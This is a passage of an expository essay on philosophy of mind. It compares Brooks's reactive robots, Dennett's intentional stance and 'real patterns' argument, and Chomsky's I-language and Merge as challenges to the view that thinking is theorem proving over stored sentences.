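Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought the whole approach was a mistake. It had produced Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that planned its movements by reasoning from a stored description of the rooms around it. Its builders kept those rooms very plain. Dennett notes that the early version could consider every frame axiom because so little in its world could change.

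From the mid-1980s Brooks built robots from layers of simple control circuits, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer might keep the robot from hitting things, and another might make it wander. A higher layer could override a lower one, but none contained a general description of the world. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that looks again whenever it needs to know something does not have to work out which stored facts are still true, so the narrow frame problem does not arise.

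The results were good for their time. Genghis, a six-legged robot about the length of a forearm, could walk over rough ground and follow people by sensing their warmth. It ran on 57 small circuits, and no single circuit controlled walking. Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from the laboratory's offices. Its hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, and its arm drew back whenever the hand had closed on something. If a person put a can in its hand, Herbert would carry it off, though nobody had programmed it to take cans from people. A planner working from a stored description would have had to infer where the can had come from.

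Maja Mataric, a former student of Brooks's, showed a group of robots moving together through a laboratory and remarked that they were flocking, but that this was not what they thought they were doing. Dennett took this as typical of the work, in which robots behaved in surprisingly clever ways without representing, or needing to represent, what they were doing.

These robots are good evidence against claim 4, that the body and the senses only deliver premises and carry out conclusions. In Herbert, the hand's reflex did part of the work a planner would otherwise have done, and there was no central program to receive its reports. McCarthy conceded something similar about people. When driving around a corner, he usually turned the steering wheel by almost exactly the right amount, but he could not have told a learner what that amount was. He thought we learn such rules through practice because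 we have no language for them.

But walking and collecting cans depend mostly on what is in front of the robot. To fetch the battery, the robot has to act on what it has learned about a room it cannot see, and avoid an explosion that its sensors would register too late. The philosopher David Kirsh made this objection in 1991, arguing that Brooks's methods might handle many tasks controlled by the current scene, but that many human activities require us to anticipate events or reason about things that are absent. Brooks had shown that a robot could do more without a central reasoner than most people expected, but not that it could do without one altogether.

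In response, Brooks and his colleagues at MIT began a more ambitious project in 1993, a humanoid robot called Cog with a head, a trunk and arms. Dennett joined as an adviser. They hoped it would develop roughly as an infant does, by adding one simple ability to another. Dennett listed curiosity, fear, friendship and eventually language among their goals for it. He wrote that installing a theorem prover at the top to handle other people's beliefs was "literally the last thing the Cog team would do".

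Cog's abilities by 1995 were much more modest. Its cameras turned towards anyone who came into the room and followed them as they moved. Dennett found that this unsettled even people who knew how it worked, and he admitted that the eyes were still effectively unseeing. Later versions could turn a crank and play with a Slinky, using circuits that adjusted the rhythm of the arms to whatever they were holding. The project wound down in the early 2000s without Cog being able to hold a conversation or do anything like the planning that R1's errand requires.

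Cog was also supposed to test Dennett's "multiple drafts" theory of consciousness, in which the brain runs many streams of processing at once and has no central place where they come together. Joanna Bryson, who worked on the robot as a graduate student, wrote in *The Attentional Spotlight* (2006) that the project had not yet fully achieved this aim.

Cog's failure doesn't show that the brain is a theorem prover. CYC had far more time and came no closer to producing a robot that could look after itself, and a small team's failure to build an artificial child in ten years is weak evidence about how children think. Cog shows only that nobody had yet got from tracking faces to reasoning about absent things by adding more mechanisms of the same kind.

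Dennett expected that the robots would need to represent some things. He told the roboticists that they underestimated how much a system can gain by representing its own activities accurately, and then representing them again in another form. He guessed that language makes this possible. An infant that babbles and half understands its own commentary may learn to label some of the states that already guide its behaviour, and then begin to manipulate them. On this view, humans do develop something like explicit reasoning, but it comes late and depends on mechanisms of a different kind. Dennett called the idea contentious and in need of much more work, and Cog could not test it because it never learned to talk.

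## Dennett's view: belief as a pattern that prediction reveals

Dennett's doubts about theorem provers followed from his account of what a belief is and did not depend on how any robot performed. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) tried to combine parts of two views of what it is to believe, for example, that there is milk in the fridge. On the first view, having a belief is like having a virus. It is a fact about the person's brain, and a good enough physiologist could find it there even if the person refused to talk. On the second view, having a belief is more like having style or talent, where the answer depends partly on who is asking and why. Dennett held that beliefs are perfectly objective, but that an observer can discern them only by taking the intentional stance, and can confirm them only by checking how well the stance predicts.

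Dennett also made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. It does not have to meet any further condition, such as having the right sentences inside it.

### How to attribute a belief

The observer first decides to treat the system as rational, then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. A little practical reasoning from these beliefs and desires will often show what the system ought to do, and the observer predicts that it will do that.

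To work out what a system believes, the observer attributes to it every truth that its experience has made available and that matters to its interests. We apply this rule strictly to each other. If a man with good eyesight was awake in the room when someone loaded a gun, hardly anyone will believe that he did not know it was loaded. But nobody expects him to know the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, though he could easily have worked it out.

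The rule does not cover false beliefs, which need a special explanation. Dennett's example is a man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on a barstool. He believes this because of other beliefs that are true, namely that he seems to see a snake and that he is sitting in a bar within a yard of the stool. Dennett guessed that the rule would account for more than ninety per cent of anyone's beliefs, though he doubted that people could agree on how to count them. Even if the Greek philosopher Democritus was wrong about all of physics, he was right about which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals.

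The observer attributes desires in a similar way, starting with a basic list, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adding whatever the system believes is a good means to these. Dennett had discussed a circularity in this method in 1971. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett thought the circularity did no harm in the long run, because people mostly have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances.

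An observer can predict behavior this way without learning much about the machinery that produces it. When the mouse sees a cat to its left, the observer can credit it with the belief that it should avoid the left if a cat is there, and with a general rule for drawing conclusions from such conditional beliefs. Or the observer can leave out the conditional belief and suppose that the mouse has a special rule leading directly from "cat to the left" to not going left. Someone programming a robot mouse would have to choose between these designs, but both give the same prediction. Dennett concluded that a successful prediction from the intentional stance neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular picture of a system's design.

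### Lecterns and thermostats

The stance works for a surprising range of things. One can say that a clam will keep its shell closed until it is convinced the danger has passed, or advise a gardener in a place with late spring storms to plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best.

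If these all count as believers, it is hard to see what does not. In a lecture in Oxford, Dennett considered the lectern in front of him. We could suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so predict that it will stay put. Dennett answered that we learn nothing new from this prediction, because we already knew that the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance lets us make predictions that we have no other practical way of making.

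A thermostat falls in between. We might allow it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But the same device, with different attachments, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states concern heat. Dennett imagined improving it step by step. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job without rebuilding it, and makes it more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about the temperature of this particular room.

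Dennett did not think that real representation begins at any particular point in this series. He thought we first find that the stance works for a system, then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations because of their role in controlling its behaviour. A theorem prover's designer works in the opposite order, starting with the representations and hoping they produce the behaviour. Dennett added that a system needs a complicated and rather special internal organisation to pass his test as well as a person does. The philosophers Ned Block and Stephen Stich still doubted that predictable behaviour was enough.

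### What a Martian would miss

His answer to the lectern has the awkward consequence that whether something has beliefs seems to depend on how clever the observer is, since on that answer the stance counts only where we have no better method. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who find us as simple as we find thermostats. They can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing share prices days ahead, without supposing that anyone believes or wants anything.

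Dennett replied that these Martians would still be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have moved his fingers in countless other ways, or someone else could have placed the order, and the market would have responded in the same way. Even if a Martian calculated each of these alternatives, it would still not know what they had in common, which is that each is a way of ordering 500 shares.

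Dennett also imagined a prediction contest in which a Martian and a human both watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She says that the caller is coming home early with the boss, and asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. It cannot understand how the human got the answer with so little information.

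Dennett admitted that the story has a flaw. A Martian who competes with a human already treats the human as someone who believes things and wants to win. Dennett could have avoided this by disguising the human as another Martian, but he thought the flaw taught a better lesson, that intelligent beings cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and those they communicate with.

The patterns also have effects. In *Real Patterns*, an article on what makes a pattern more than an illusion, Dennett (1991) gives the example of a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning will affect the size of the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters. To explain the crowd, one should therefore ask what people came to believe when they saw the sign.

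### Measuring a pattern in 900 dots

Dennett used a pattern that can be measured to answer the suspicion that such patterns exist only in the observer's mind. He had a computer print six pictures, each with 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. In each row, groups of ten black dots alternated with groups of ten white, starting with black, to form five black bars. The computer then changed some of the dots at random. The share of wrong dots ranged from 1 to 50 per cent across the six pictures.

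We can always send someone one of the pictures by stating the colour of each dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is a single choice between two options). If only nine dots don't fit the bars, it is shorter to send the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one dot, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the nine exceptions take 90 bits. If we allow 50 bits for the rule and the number of exceptions, the whole message takes 140 bits.

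This method saves nothing once 90 dots are wrong, because the list of exceptions alone takes 900 bits. But there is a better one. The sender and receiver can agree on a numbered catalogue of all the ways to choose 90 dots out of 900. It has about 2⁴¹⁸ entries, so 418 bits are enough to identify the right one. The same calculation for all of Dennett's noise levels, again allowing 50 bits for the rule, gives these approximate figures:

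| Wrong dots | Bits for the exceptions | Bits in all | Saving over 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 70 | 120 | 780 |
| 90 (10%) | 418 | 468 | 432 |
| 225 (25%) | 725 | 775 | 125 |
| 297 (33%) | 818 | 868 | 32 |
| 450 (50%) | 895 | 945 | none |

At 50 per cent, nobody can see the bars, and mentioning them makes the message longer. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. He based this on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one with no description much shorter than itself. Naming the last picture "F" and sending only the letter does not count as a shorter description, because the receiver would need a name for every possible picture, and there are so many that a typical name would take 900 bits.

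Two observers may notice different patterns and both be right. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, betting on the colour of the next dot. Jones uses the rule for the bars, expects to be wrong a third of the time, and gets rich. Brown finds some order in what Jones takes for noise and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but has to do much more work for each bet. If Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, Jones can reply that he would have lost his money by betting on an illusion.

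Like Jones's method, the intentional stance is quick but leads to mistakes, and someone who knew enough about the brain could avoid some of them. Churchland expected neuroscience eventually to find a pattern so much better that people would stop thinking that beliefs exist. Dennett allowed that this might happen but was willing to bet against it, because a description that explained all the noise might be almost as long as the dot-by-dot list. He also rejected the view, which he associated with the philosopher Richard Rorty, that the stance is just a popular game. Astrology is popular too, but the only people who have got rich from its patterns did so by selling them to others, since nobody has got rich by betting on them.

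Dennett's most surprising conclusion was that if two interpretations predict a person's behavior equally well, there might be no deeper fact about which one describes her real beliefs. He imagined two observers who interpret the same woman, Ella, differently. Their predictions usually agree. They sometimes differ, even about whether she will take her own life, but over the years each observer is right about equally often. The conclusion is hard to accept, because if one observer predicts her death and she dies, that observer seems to have understood her better. Dennett replied that the other observer can attribute this failure to noise, just as the first did when Ella ordered the steak instead of the lobster. He argued only that such a tie was possible, and in 1981 he had called the problem practically negligible for human beings.

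Philosophers have disagreed about whether this view makes Dennett a realist about beliefs. He ended *Real Patterns* by leaving the label to anyone who found it helpful, and in *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993) he admitted that he shied away from ultimate conclusions about reality. Millhouse (2021) proposed a stricter test, under which a physical system really has a pattern only if a short program can compute the interpretation under which the pattern appears. This makes it harder to use a contrived interpretation to read a pattern into a system. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, used Dennett's idea to explain learning, arguing that people build their internal models of the world by extracting real patterns from what they sense.

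### Order that no rule spells out

The program that printed the bars contained a rule about bars. Dennett needed to show that a pattern could be just as real without such a rule, and he began with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It runs on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At every step, a cell is on if exactly three of its neighbours were on. If exactly two were on, the cell stays as it was. Every other cell is off.

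Nothing in the rule is about movement, and no cell ever moves. Yet one arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal. Another arrangement, the eater, can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. In principle, someone could build a working computer from such parts and have it play chess. It would need about 10 trillion cells, and a screen showing each cell as a square millimetre would be about three kilometres across. A person who knew the computer was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one, without updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

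The giant chess-playing computer in Life is a good example of a pattern that does not appear in the basic laws, but it does not settle the argument with Fodor. The computer would still be running a chess program, and someone who understood its design could find symbols for the pieces and the board. Fodor thought that there were sentence-like structures at some level between the nerve cells and the person, not that single cells had beliefs, and the Life computer has such a level.

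Dennett's second set of dots illustrates the point better. He scattered black dots so that they were thickest around five evenly spaced columns and gradually thinned out between them. The program then chose vertical strips three dots high at random and changed every dot in each strip to the colour of the majority. After many repetitions, the grey areas between the columns had mostly turned black or white, and the picture looked very much like the one with the bars. The program contained no instruction to draw an edge. A careful observer could tell the two kinds of picture apart, because the edges in the second kind are more often a dot or so out of place. But anyone who only wanted to predict the dots could describe both as bars.

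Dennett and Churchland suspected that something similar makes our beliefs look as definite as sentences. The underlying brain state may be complicated and full of gradations, but a person reporting it has to choose one word or another, so the definiteness would come from language. Fodor thought instead that the sharp pattern exists inside the brain, as the rule for the bars existed in the first program, and that errors of memory and performance blur it.

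In *True Believers*, Dennett was sure that people's behaviour shows the pattern that the intentional stance describes, but he left open whether a matching pattern in the brain produces it. He saw some reason to think so, because the brain is finite but can learn new words and theories almost without limit, and the only known system of representation with this ability is human language. The argument for a language of thought, he wrote, came down to asking what else it could be. In 1981 he expected some version of the hypothesis to prove correct, as long as one was free to weaken it a great deal. He was less friendly to it in *Intuition Pumps*, a piece in his own words on the website Edge. There he called the idea of memory as a store of written things a bad metaphor, and argued that a language of thought makes no sense without that metaphor.

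### Engines that respond only to form

If the brain does not contain the sentences, Dennett still had to explain why people behave so much as if it did. He thought the easy answer, that evolution has designed us to believe and want roughly what we ought to, was true but uninformative. It leaves out how the machinery works, which he admitted nobody knew.

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe a drinks machine that takes American quarters. It checks physical properties such as a coin's weight and thickness, and accepts any coin that passes. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same stock as US quarters, so the machine accepts both. If its owner moves it to Panama, it can go on working with no change to its insides. But accepting a quarter-balboa, which would have been a mistake in the United States, is now correct, and accepting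 a US quarter is now a mistake.

Dennett calls a device like this a syntactic engine. It responds only to the form of its inputs, meaning physical properties such as shape, weight or voltage. A semantic engine would respond to meaning. It would accept a coin because the coin was legal money, and would detect a change in the law. No physical mechanism can do this directly, since the law does not physically act on the sensors in the slot.

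Brains are in the same position, because a nerve cell responds to chemicals and electrical changes, not to what they mean. In his *overview of my work in philosophy* (2010), Dennett wrote that evolution could still design brains that very reliably do the right thing, judged by meaning. They are syntactic engines that can "mimic the competence of semantic engines". He had first published the idea in 1969 and called it the foundation of everything he had done since.

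The drinks machine also shows how this mimicry can improve. If false coins of a certain weight become common, the manufacturer will fit a better sensor, and will stop making improvements when they cost more than they save. Natural selection similarly favours animals whose simple tests usually give the right result. A newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees. Its brain cannot detect motherhood, but the first moving thing is usually its mother, so detecting movement is enough. If the first moving thing is a person, the duckling follows the person. Dennett noted that we then say it "believes" the person is its mother, but with heavy quotation marks. The same mechanism explains why the intentional stance usually works for ducklings and why it sometimes fails.

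A logicist can accept nearly all of this, because a theorem prover is a syntactic engine too. When it removes a statement from one clause and its negation from another, it only matches symbols. Logic ensures that the result is true if the original clauses were, which is why it seemed a promising way to get a machine to respect meaning. The disagreement is about which kind of syntactic engine the brain is. A theorem prover relies on rules that work for any subject matter but don't guarantee that the premises are true. The duckling relies on a simple test that works only in the right surroundings, and Dennett thought that brains consisted largely of such mechanisms.

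Dennett also had a way to tell when a theory had failed to explain intelligence. He compared talk of signals, messages or commands in the brain to taking out a loan. A message needs someone to understand it, so the theorist has borrowed some intelligence and must repay it by replacing the one who understands with mechanisms that understand nothing. Dennett called a theory that says only that people act rationally on their beliefs vacuous as psychology, because it assumes intelligence without explaining it. A theorem prover does explain part of that intelligence, since a machine can apply the resolution rule without understanding anything. But if the programmer has already picked out the relevant premises, much of the intelligence is still unexplained.

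### The mind as a gadget

Dennett gave his fullest opinion of the logicists in his 1988 essay on philosophers and artificial intelligence. He complained that philosophers wanted the mind to be either a crystal, governed by a few deep and elegant laws, or an impenetrable mystery. He preferred Minsky's proposal, made in a debate with Chomsky ten years earlier, that psychology might turn out to be like engineering. The mind would then be a gadget, with some elegant parts and many clumsy fixes that work. Programmers call such fixes kludges, and biology is full of them. The panda's "thumb", for instance, is an enlarged wrist bone.

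A mind that is a gadget may still use some logic. The projects Dennett found promising were orderly in some respects and used disorder and inconsistency in others. He warned against ruling out designs by pure argument, citing the supposed proofs that bumblebees cannot fly, and preferred to build the systems and see whether they worked. His view of the mind as a gadget was therefore a bet, though he had some reason for it in the record of the logicists' programs.

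His main biological reason came from Dennett's essay of the following year. A programmer who designs a system from the top down, giving every part a job, must know in advance what problems the system will meet. Evolution has no foresight. It produces much material with no particular purpose, some of which becomes useful later.

He saw something similar in connectionist networks, which consist of many simple units and learn by adjusting the connections between them. If a researcher disables a unit that seems to be the network's symbol for a dog, because it is active whenever the subject is dogs, the network still recognises dogs almost as well as before. If the researcher keeps the units that seem to stand for something and disables the ones that look like noise, the network stops working. A theorem prover, by contrast, keeps working if someone deletes material that its proofs never use, but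 if someone deletes its only premise about dogs, every proof that needs the premise fails.

In the essay on Cog, Dennett discussed the psychologist Alan Leslie's proposal that people understand each other through a "theory of mind mechanism". If the mechanism is simply whatever in the brain gives people this ability, Dennett thought they obviously have one. But he considered a separate module, with axioms about belief and desire and a theorem prover to apply them, "too brittle, too unbiological". He called such structures wrong as models of the process, but sometimes valuable as descriptions of the competence under idealised conditions. For example, the proof about the candy in the jar can help a researcher recognise an observer's mistake, even if no observer thinks that way.

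Of the five claims in the image of the theorem prover, Dennett fully accepted only claim 1, that an observer can predict behaviour from rational beliefs and desires. He rejected claim 2, that the brain stores beliefs as sentence-like items, as a general account, though in 1981 he thought a much weaker version might be true. He accepted claim 3, that thinking is deduction, only as an idealised description of what thinkers can do. He rejected claim 4, that the body merely delivers premises and carries out conclusions. He rejected claim 5, that thought in words is the reasoning itself, for most of our mental life, but made an exception for people who have language.

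### What language adds

Language lets people want things that no other animal could, such as Dennett's example of a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread, butter and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. It can also make people more precise than they meant to be, as in his joke about a customer who asks for some baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. Dennett thought we are so used to stating our beliefs and desires in exact words that we come to imagine them as sentences stored in the head.

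We then have to decide what to do with the sentences we hear, read and remember. We may forget a sentence, or put it in what Dennett called the pile labelled TRUE or the pile labelled FALSE. Anyone who sorts a sentence in this way has bet on whether it is true, and so has an opinion in Dennett's sense. A person's opinions can differ from their beliefs. A nervous passenger may sincerely judge the sentence "flying is safe" to be true and still grip the armrest at every bump.

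Dennett used the distinction against Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin, who had argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that the girl loves John can also think that John loves the girl. This is easy to explain if thoughts are made of parts that can be rearranged, like words. Fodor and McLaughlin assumed that many animals also think systematically, but Dennett thought that some plainly do not. A monkey may well think that a lion wants to eat it, but we have no reason to suppose that the monkey can think of eating the lion. He cited experiments in which vervet monkeys failed tests of inference in very strange ways. If he was right, the systematic thinking we find in people is largely a product of language, and is poor evidence about how brains worked before language existed.

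This leaves room for explicit reasoning. Dennett suggested that language turns the brain into a different "virtual machine", which in computing means a machine that exists only because another one is running the right program. A telephone can become a pocket calculator, though its circuits look nothing like a calculator's. People likewise learn arithmetic, logic, writing and map-making, and can then do things their brains did not evolve to do. Dennett called these inventions cognitive wheels, this time as a compliment. A student who works through the proof about the precipice with pencil and paper really is applying the resolution rule to sentences, one line at a time. But this is a learned skill, and the brain that learned it need not have been a theorem prover already.

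The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince had raised a difficulty for this kind of account. If a child needs symbols and rules to learn a language, then they cannot come from language. Dennett replied that Pinker and Prince had shown at most that a child needs some symbols and rules before mastering the language completely. A child who half understands a language might acquire a few symbols as a by-product and use them to learn the rest. This possibility removes the apparent circularity, but it does not explain how a child without any symbols acquires the first ones. Dennett described the sharp division between beliefs and opinions as a hunch about what psychology would find.

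## Chomsky's view: unconscious computation beneath verbal thought

Newell and Simon presented their Logic Theory Machine at a meeting at MIT on 11 September 1956, the same day that the linguist Noam Chomsky read a paper there on formal models of language. Simon wrote in 1969 that linguistics and artificial intelligence rested on the same view of the human mind, but by 1989 he saw a wide gulf between them. Dennett tells this history in *Chomsky Contra Darwin*, part of *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Linguistics and artificial intelligence both explained the mind by computation over symbols, but Chomsky thought the computation behind language was special to language, and that people could observe hardly any of it in themselves.

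Chomsky came to call his subject I-language, the unconscious system in a speaker's mind that generates linguistic expressions. The "I" stands for internal, individual and intensional, which here means that the particular procedure matters as well as the sentences it yields. According to *What Kind of Creatures Are We?* (2016), the system generates an unlimited number of structured expressions and connects them with thought on one side and with sound or sign on the other. In *Linguistics and Brain Science*, Chomsky (2000) compares a person's language to their visual system. Two neighbours who speak English each have their own language, and neither is trying to match an external standard.

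### A rule that speakers obey but cannot state

One of Chomsky's examples is the question "Can eagles that fly swim?" English speakers understand this as a question about whether the eagles can swim, not whether they can fly, even though "fly" is closer to "can" in the sentence.

A rule that joined "can" to the nearest verb would be easy to apply, since it would only require counting words. Speakers follow a different rule, which depends on how the words group together:

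*can [eagles [that fly]] [swim]*

We enter one pair of brackets to get from "can" to "swim", but two to get to "fly", because "that fly" is part of the description of the eagles. "Can" goes with the verb that is the fewest brackets away, however many words come in between. In "Can eagles that fly over the lake every morning swim?", "swim" is the ninth word after "can", but the question is still about swimming. Similarly, in "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", "instinctively" goes with "swim". The sentence cannot mean that eagles which fly by instinct also swim, even though that thought makes sense.

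Chomsky held that rules of this kind depend on structure in every language, and that children get them right with little or no evidence. He explained this by arguing that the part of the mind that works out meaning has no access to word order, so children never consider the simpler rule. Programs trained on huge amounts of text now handle such questions well, but Chomsky had already argued that such success would not explain why human languages avoid the simpler rule.

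People who answer correctly at once can rarely say how they did it. If they try to observe their own minds at work, they notice that they have understood the question, but not any counting of brackets. Linguists had to find the rule by comparing sentences, much as they would for a language they did not speak.

### The silent parts of a sentence

The basic operation in Chomsky's later theory is Merge, which takes two expressions and forms a set containing both:

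*Merge(X, Y) = {X, Y}*

A set has no order, so {read, books} is the same as {books, read}. Leaving tense aside, "Which book did John read?" takes four steps:

1. Merge "which" and "book": {which, book}.
2. Merge "read" with the result: {read, {which, book}}.
3. Merge "John" with that: {John, {read, {which, book}}}.
4. Merge {which, book} with the whole of line 3, which already contains it: {{which, book}, {John, {read, {which, book}}}}.

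The phrase "which book" now occurs twice. The outer copy makes the sentence a question about books, and the inner copy, next to "read", shows that John read a book. Chomsky gives the meaning as "for which book x, John read the book x", which is close to how a logician would write it. A separate process, externalization, then puts the words in order, gives them sounds or signs, and leaves out the inner copy.

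The silent copy can affect meaning. The question "Which of his pictures did they persuade the museum that every painter likes best?" can be answered "his first one", meaning a different picture for each painter. The similar question "Which of his pictures persuaded the museum that every painter likes flowers?" cannot be answered this way. On Chomsky's account, the first question has a silent copy of "which of his pictures" after "likes", within the range of "every painter", so "his" can refer to each painter in turn. The second question has no copy in that position.

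Inner speech is the voice in the head that people notice when they rehearse a telephone number or plan what to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* describes it as tied to a natural language and often open to introspection. It comes in English or Japanese, its words have an order, and people can tell whether two words they say silently would rhyme. If Chomsky is right, externalization adds these features, so a sentence in the head has already been through most of externalization and lost its silent copy by the time anyone notices it.

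Chomsky wrote that only "scattered fragments" of this internal activity reach consciousness, though he added that a complete expression sometimes appears too quickly for the speech muscles to be involved. He also thought that people use language far more for thinking than for talking, and put the internal share at "probably 99.9%" in a remark that appears in *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space*. This figure is hard to justify. Chomsky relied partly on introspection, which can't count events that never become conscious. The evidence about the eagles is much better, because any speaker can check it.

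In *Chomsky's Anomaly*, the sociologist Norbert Wiley took Chomsky's language of thinking to be inner speech, and argued that its free and broken syntax weakens the case for a universal grammar. But fragments in consciousness tell us little about the system that produced them, just as an ungrammatical note on an envelope may have been written by someone who speaks perfectly good English. Wiley's objection would be serious if I-language were only inner speech, and Chomsky encouraged that reading when he called the internal use of language a kind of dialogue.

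### An objection to the theorem prover

These ideas suggest an argument against claim 3, that thinking is deduction over stored sentences, and claim 5, that the thought we can put into words is the reasoning itself. Chomsky did not set it out in this form, but most of the premises are his:

1. People build and interpret sentences by computations whose steps they cannot observe in themselves.
2. Inner speech consists of words in order and with a sound, and the computations supply order and sound only at a late stage.
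3. What a sentence means, and so what follows from it, depends on structure that the string of words does not display.
4. So the words a person notices are not the process that gives the thought its meaning, and they leave out some of what a reasoner would need. Claim 5 is false.
5. The hidden computations put expressions together. They do not derive conclusions from premises.
6. So some of the work in verbal thinking is not deduction. Claim 3 is false, at least if it is meant to cover all thinking.

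The case against claim 5 is fairly strong. It would fail if people could reason with bare strings of words, but the two questions about painters have different possible answers, and no sound marks the difference at the place where the copy is missing. Conscious words may still be part of the reasoning. Chomsky thought that the fragments interact closely with the processes we cannot observe. Someone doing long multiplication in their head may repeat "carry the three" so as not to lose the number, and the repetition is then a step in the calculation, even if unconscious processes are also involved.

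The case against claim 3 is weaker. A logicist can accept that grammar builds the formulas and then add a theorem prover that reasons with them. The contrast between building and deducing is also not sharp. In 1983 the computer scientists Fernando Pereira and David Warren showed that a program can analyse a sentence by proving theorems about it. The program derives that "eagles that fly swim" is a sentence from the premises that "eagles that fly" is a noun phrase and "swim" is a verb phrase, together with a rule for joining them. This is deduction, but its conclusion is about words, so it does not help anyone decide whether an eagle in the water needs rescuing.

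Chomsky also does not object to the idea of symbols in the head. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn recalled, in *Chomsky and Representational Realism*, that the computer made it easier to take talk of inner rules and representations literally, because it was a physical system that plainly had them. In this respect Chomsky is closer to Fodor than to Brooks, whose robots were meant to work without any central description.

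### Hidden grammar or thought without language

People who appeal to processes beneath inner speech sometimes mean grammatical computation and sometimes mean thought that is not in any spoken language. The evidence about the eagles concerns grammatical computation. It shows that people do not know how they form and understand sentences, but they could still do all their reasoning in sentences.

In 2016 Chomsky suggested that the expressions I-language builds, before they acquire order and sound, are a kind of language of thought, and "quite possibly the only" one. If so, the brain uses sentence-like items, at least while it is thinking. This would support a modest version of claim 2, though an expression that exists while someone is thinking need not be a belief stored in the brain.

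Finding thought without any language would be a different discovery. Evidence for it has to come from reasoning in creatures or people who cannot use language, and studies of brain damage are among the best tests. Chomsky mentioned honeybees, which find flowers after watching another bee's dance. James Gould had reported that they do not leave the hive if the dance directs them to the middle of a lake. They would seem to be inferring from the reported location whether food could be there. But in 2008 Margaret Wray and her colleagues found that bees did not reject dances for a feeder on a lake.

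In the same essay, Chomsky described conceptual systems with properties independent of the language faculty. This leaves more room for thought without language than his 2016 suggestion does, though the two are compatible if those systems do something less than full thinking. If he had shown that people reason without I-language, claim 5 would be false for that reasoning. Claim 3 might still be true, because a brain could carry out deductions in an inner language of the kind Fodor believed animals also have.

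### Knowing a grammar and believing something

Chomsky had long maintained that speakers know the rules of their grammar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the philosopher Robert Matthews's account of the "received view" that speakers have an explicit internal representation of these rules and use it whenever they speak or understand. Other writers call the knowledge "tacit", usually meaning only that it is unconscious. An unconscious rule might still be explicit in the sense that it is stored as a separate item in memory, like a file that a computer reads but never displays.

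Many philosophers found it odd to call this knowledge. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia understands the statement, believes it, and can usually give a reason for it. But a five-year-old who understands the question about the eagles has no idea what a relative clause is. In the 1970s Chomsky offered to replace "know" with an invented word, "cognize". In his terms, people cognize the rules of their grammar and the innate principles behind them. Cognizing is like knowing, except that it need not be conscious. This avoids an argument about the word "know", but it leaves open how much cognizing resembles belief.

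Stephen Stich argued in 1978 that beliefs differ greatly from states such as those that store grammar, which he called subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. We can usually become aware of our beliefs, and they combine freely with one another to produce new ones. Suppose you believe a linguist who tells you that if English has a certain rule, r, then Chomsky is badly mistaken, and suppose r really is one of the rules your brain uses. The stored rule alone will never lead you to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if a friend persuades you that English has rule r, you will conclude it immediately, even if your friend is wrong.

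A theorem prover with a single store of axioms would behave differently. Given the clauses r and ¬r ∨ Mistaken(Chomsky), the resolution rule yields Mistaken(Chomsky) in one step. Either the grammar is stored separately from the person's beliefs, or it is in a form the prover can't read. This is a difficulty for the logicist's agent as Dennett described it, which keeps everything it knows in one language and reasons with one inference engine. A designer could avoid it by giving the machine several provers, each with its own axioms.

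The isolation seems to run in the other direction too. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli, whose work Chomsky describes, taught people an invented language with some rules based on word order instead of structure. Ordinary adults failed to find these rules, though they easily solved comparable puzzles that did not look like language. They evidently had the general intelligence to find the rules, but did not use it on something they took for a language.

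The intentional stance does not help much with grammar either. A rational learner with little evidence might well prefer the nearest-verb rule, because it is simpler. To predict that every child will use the other rule, an observer needs to know how the child is built, which means taking the design stance. Once we know a person's language, the intentional stance works well for predicting what they will do when someone asks them about eagles.

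### Do the rules guide speakers or only fit what they do?

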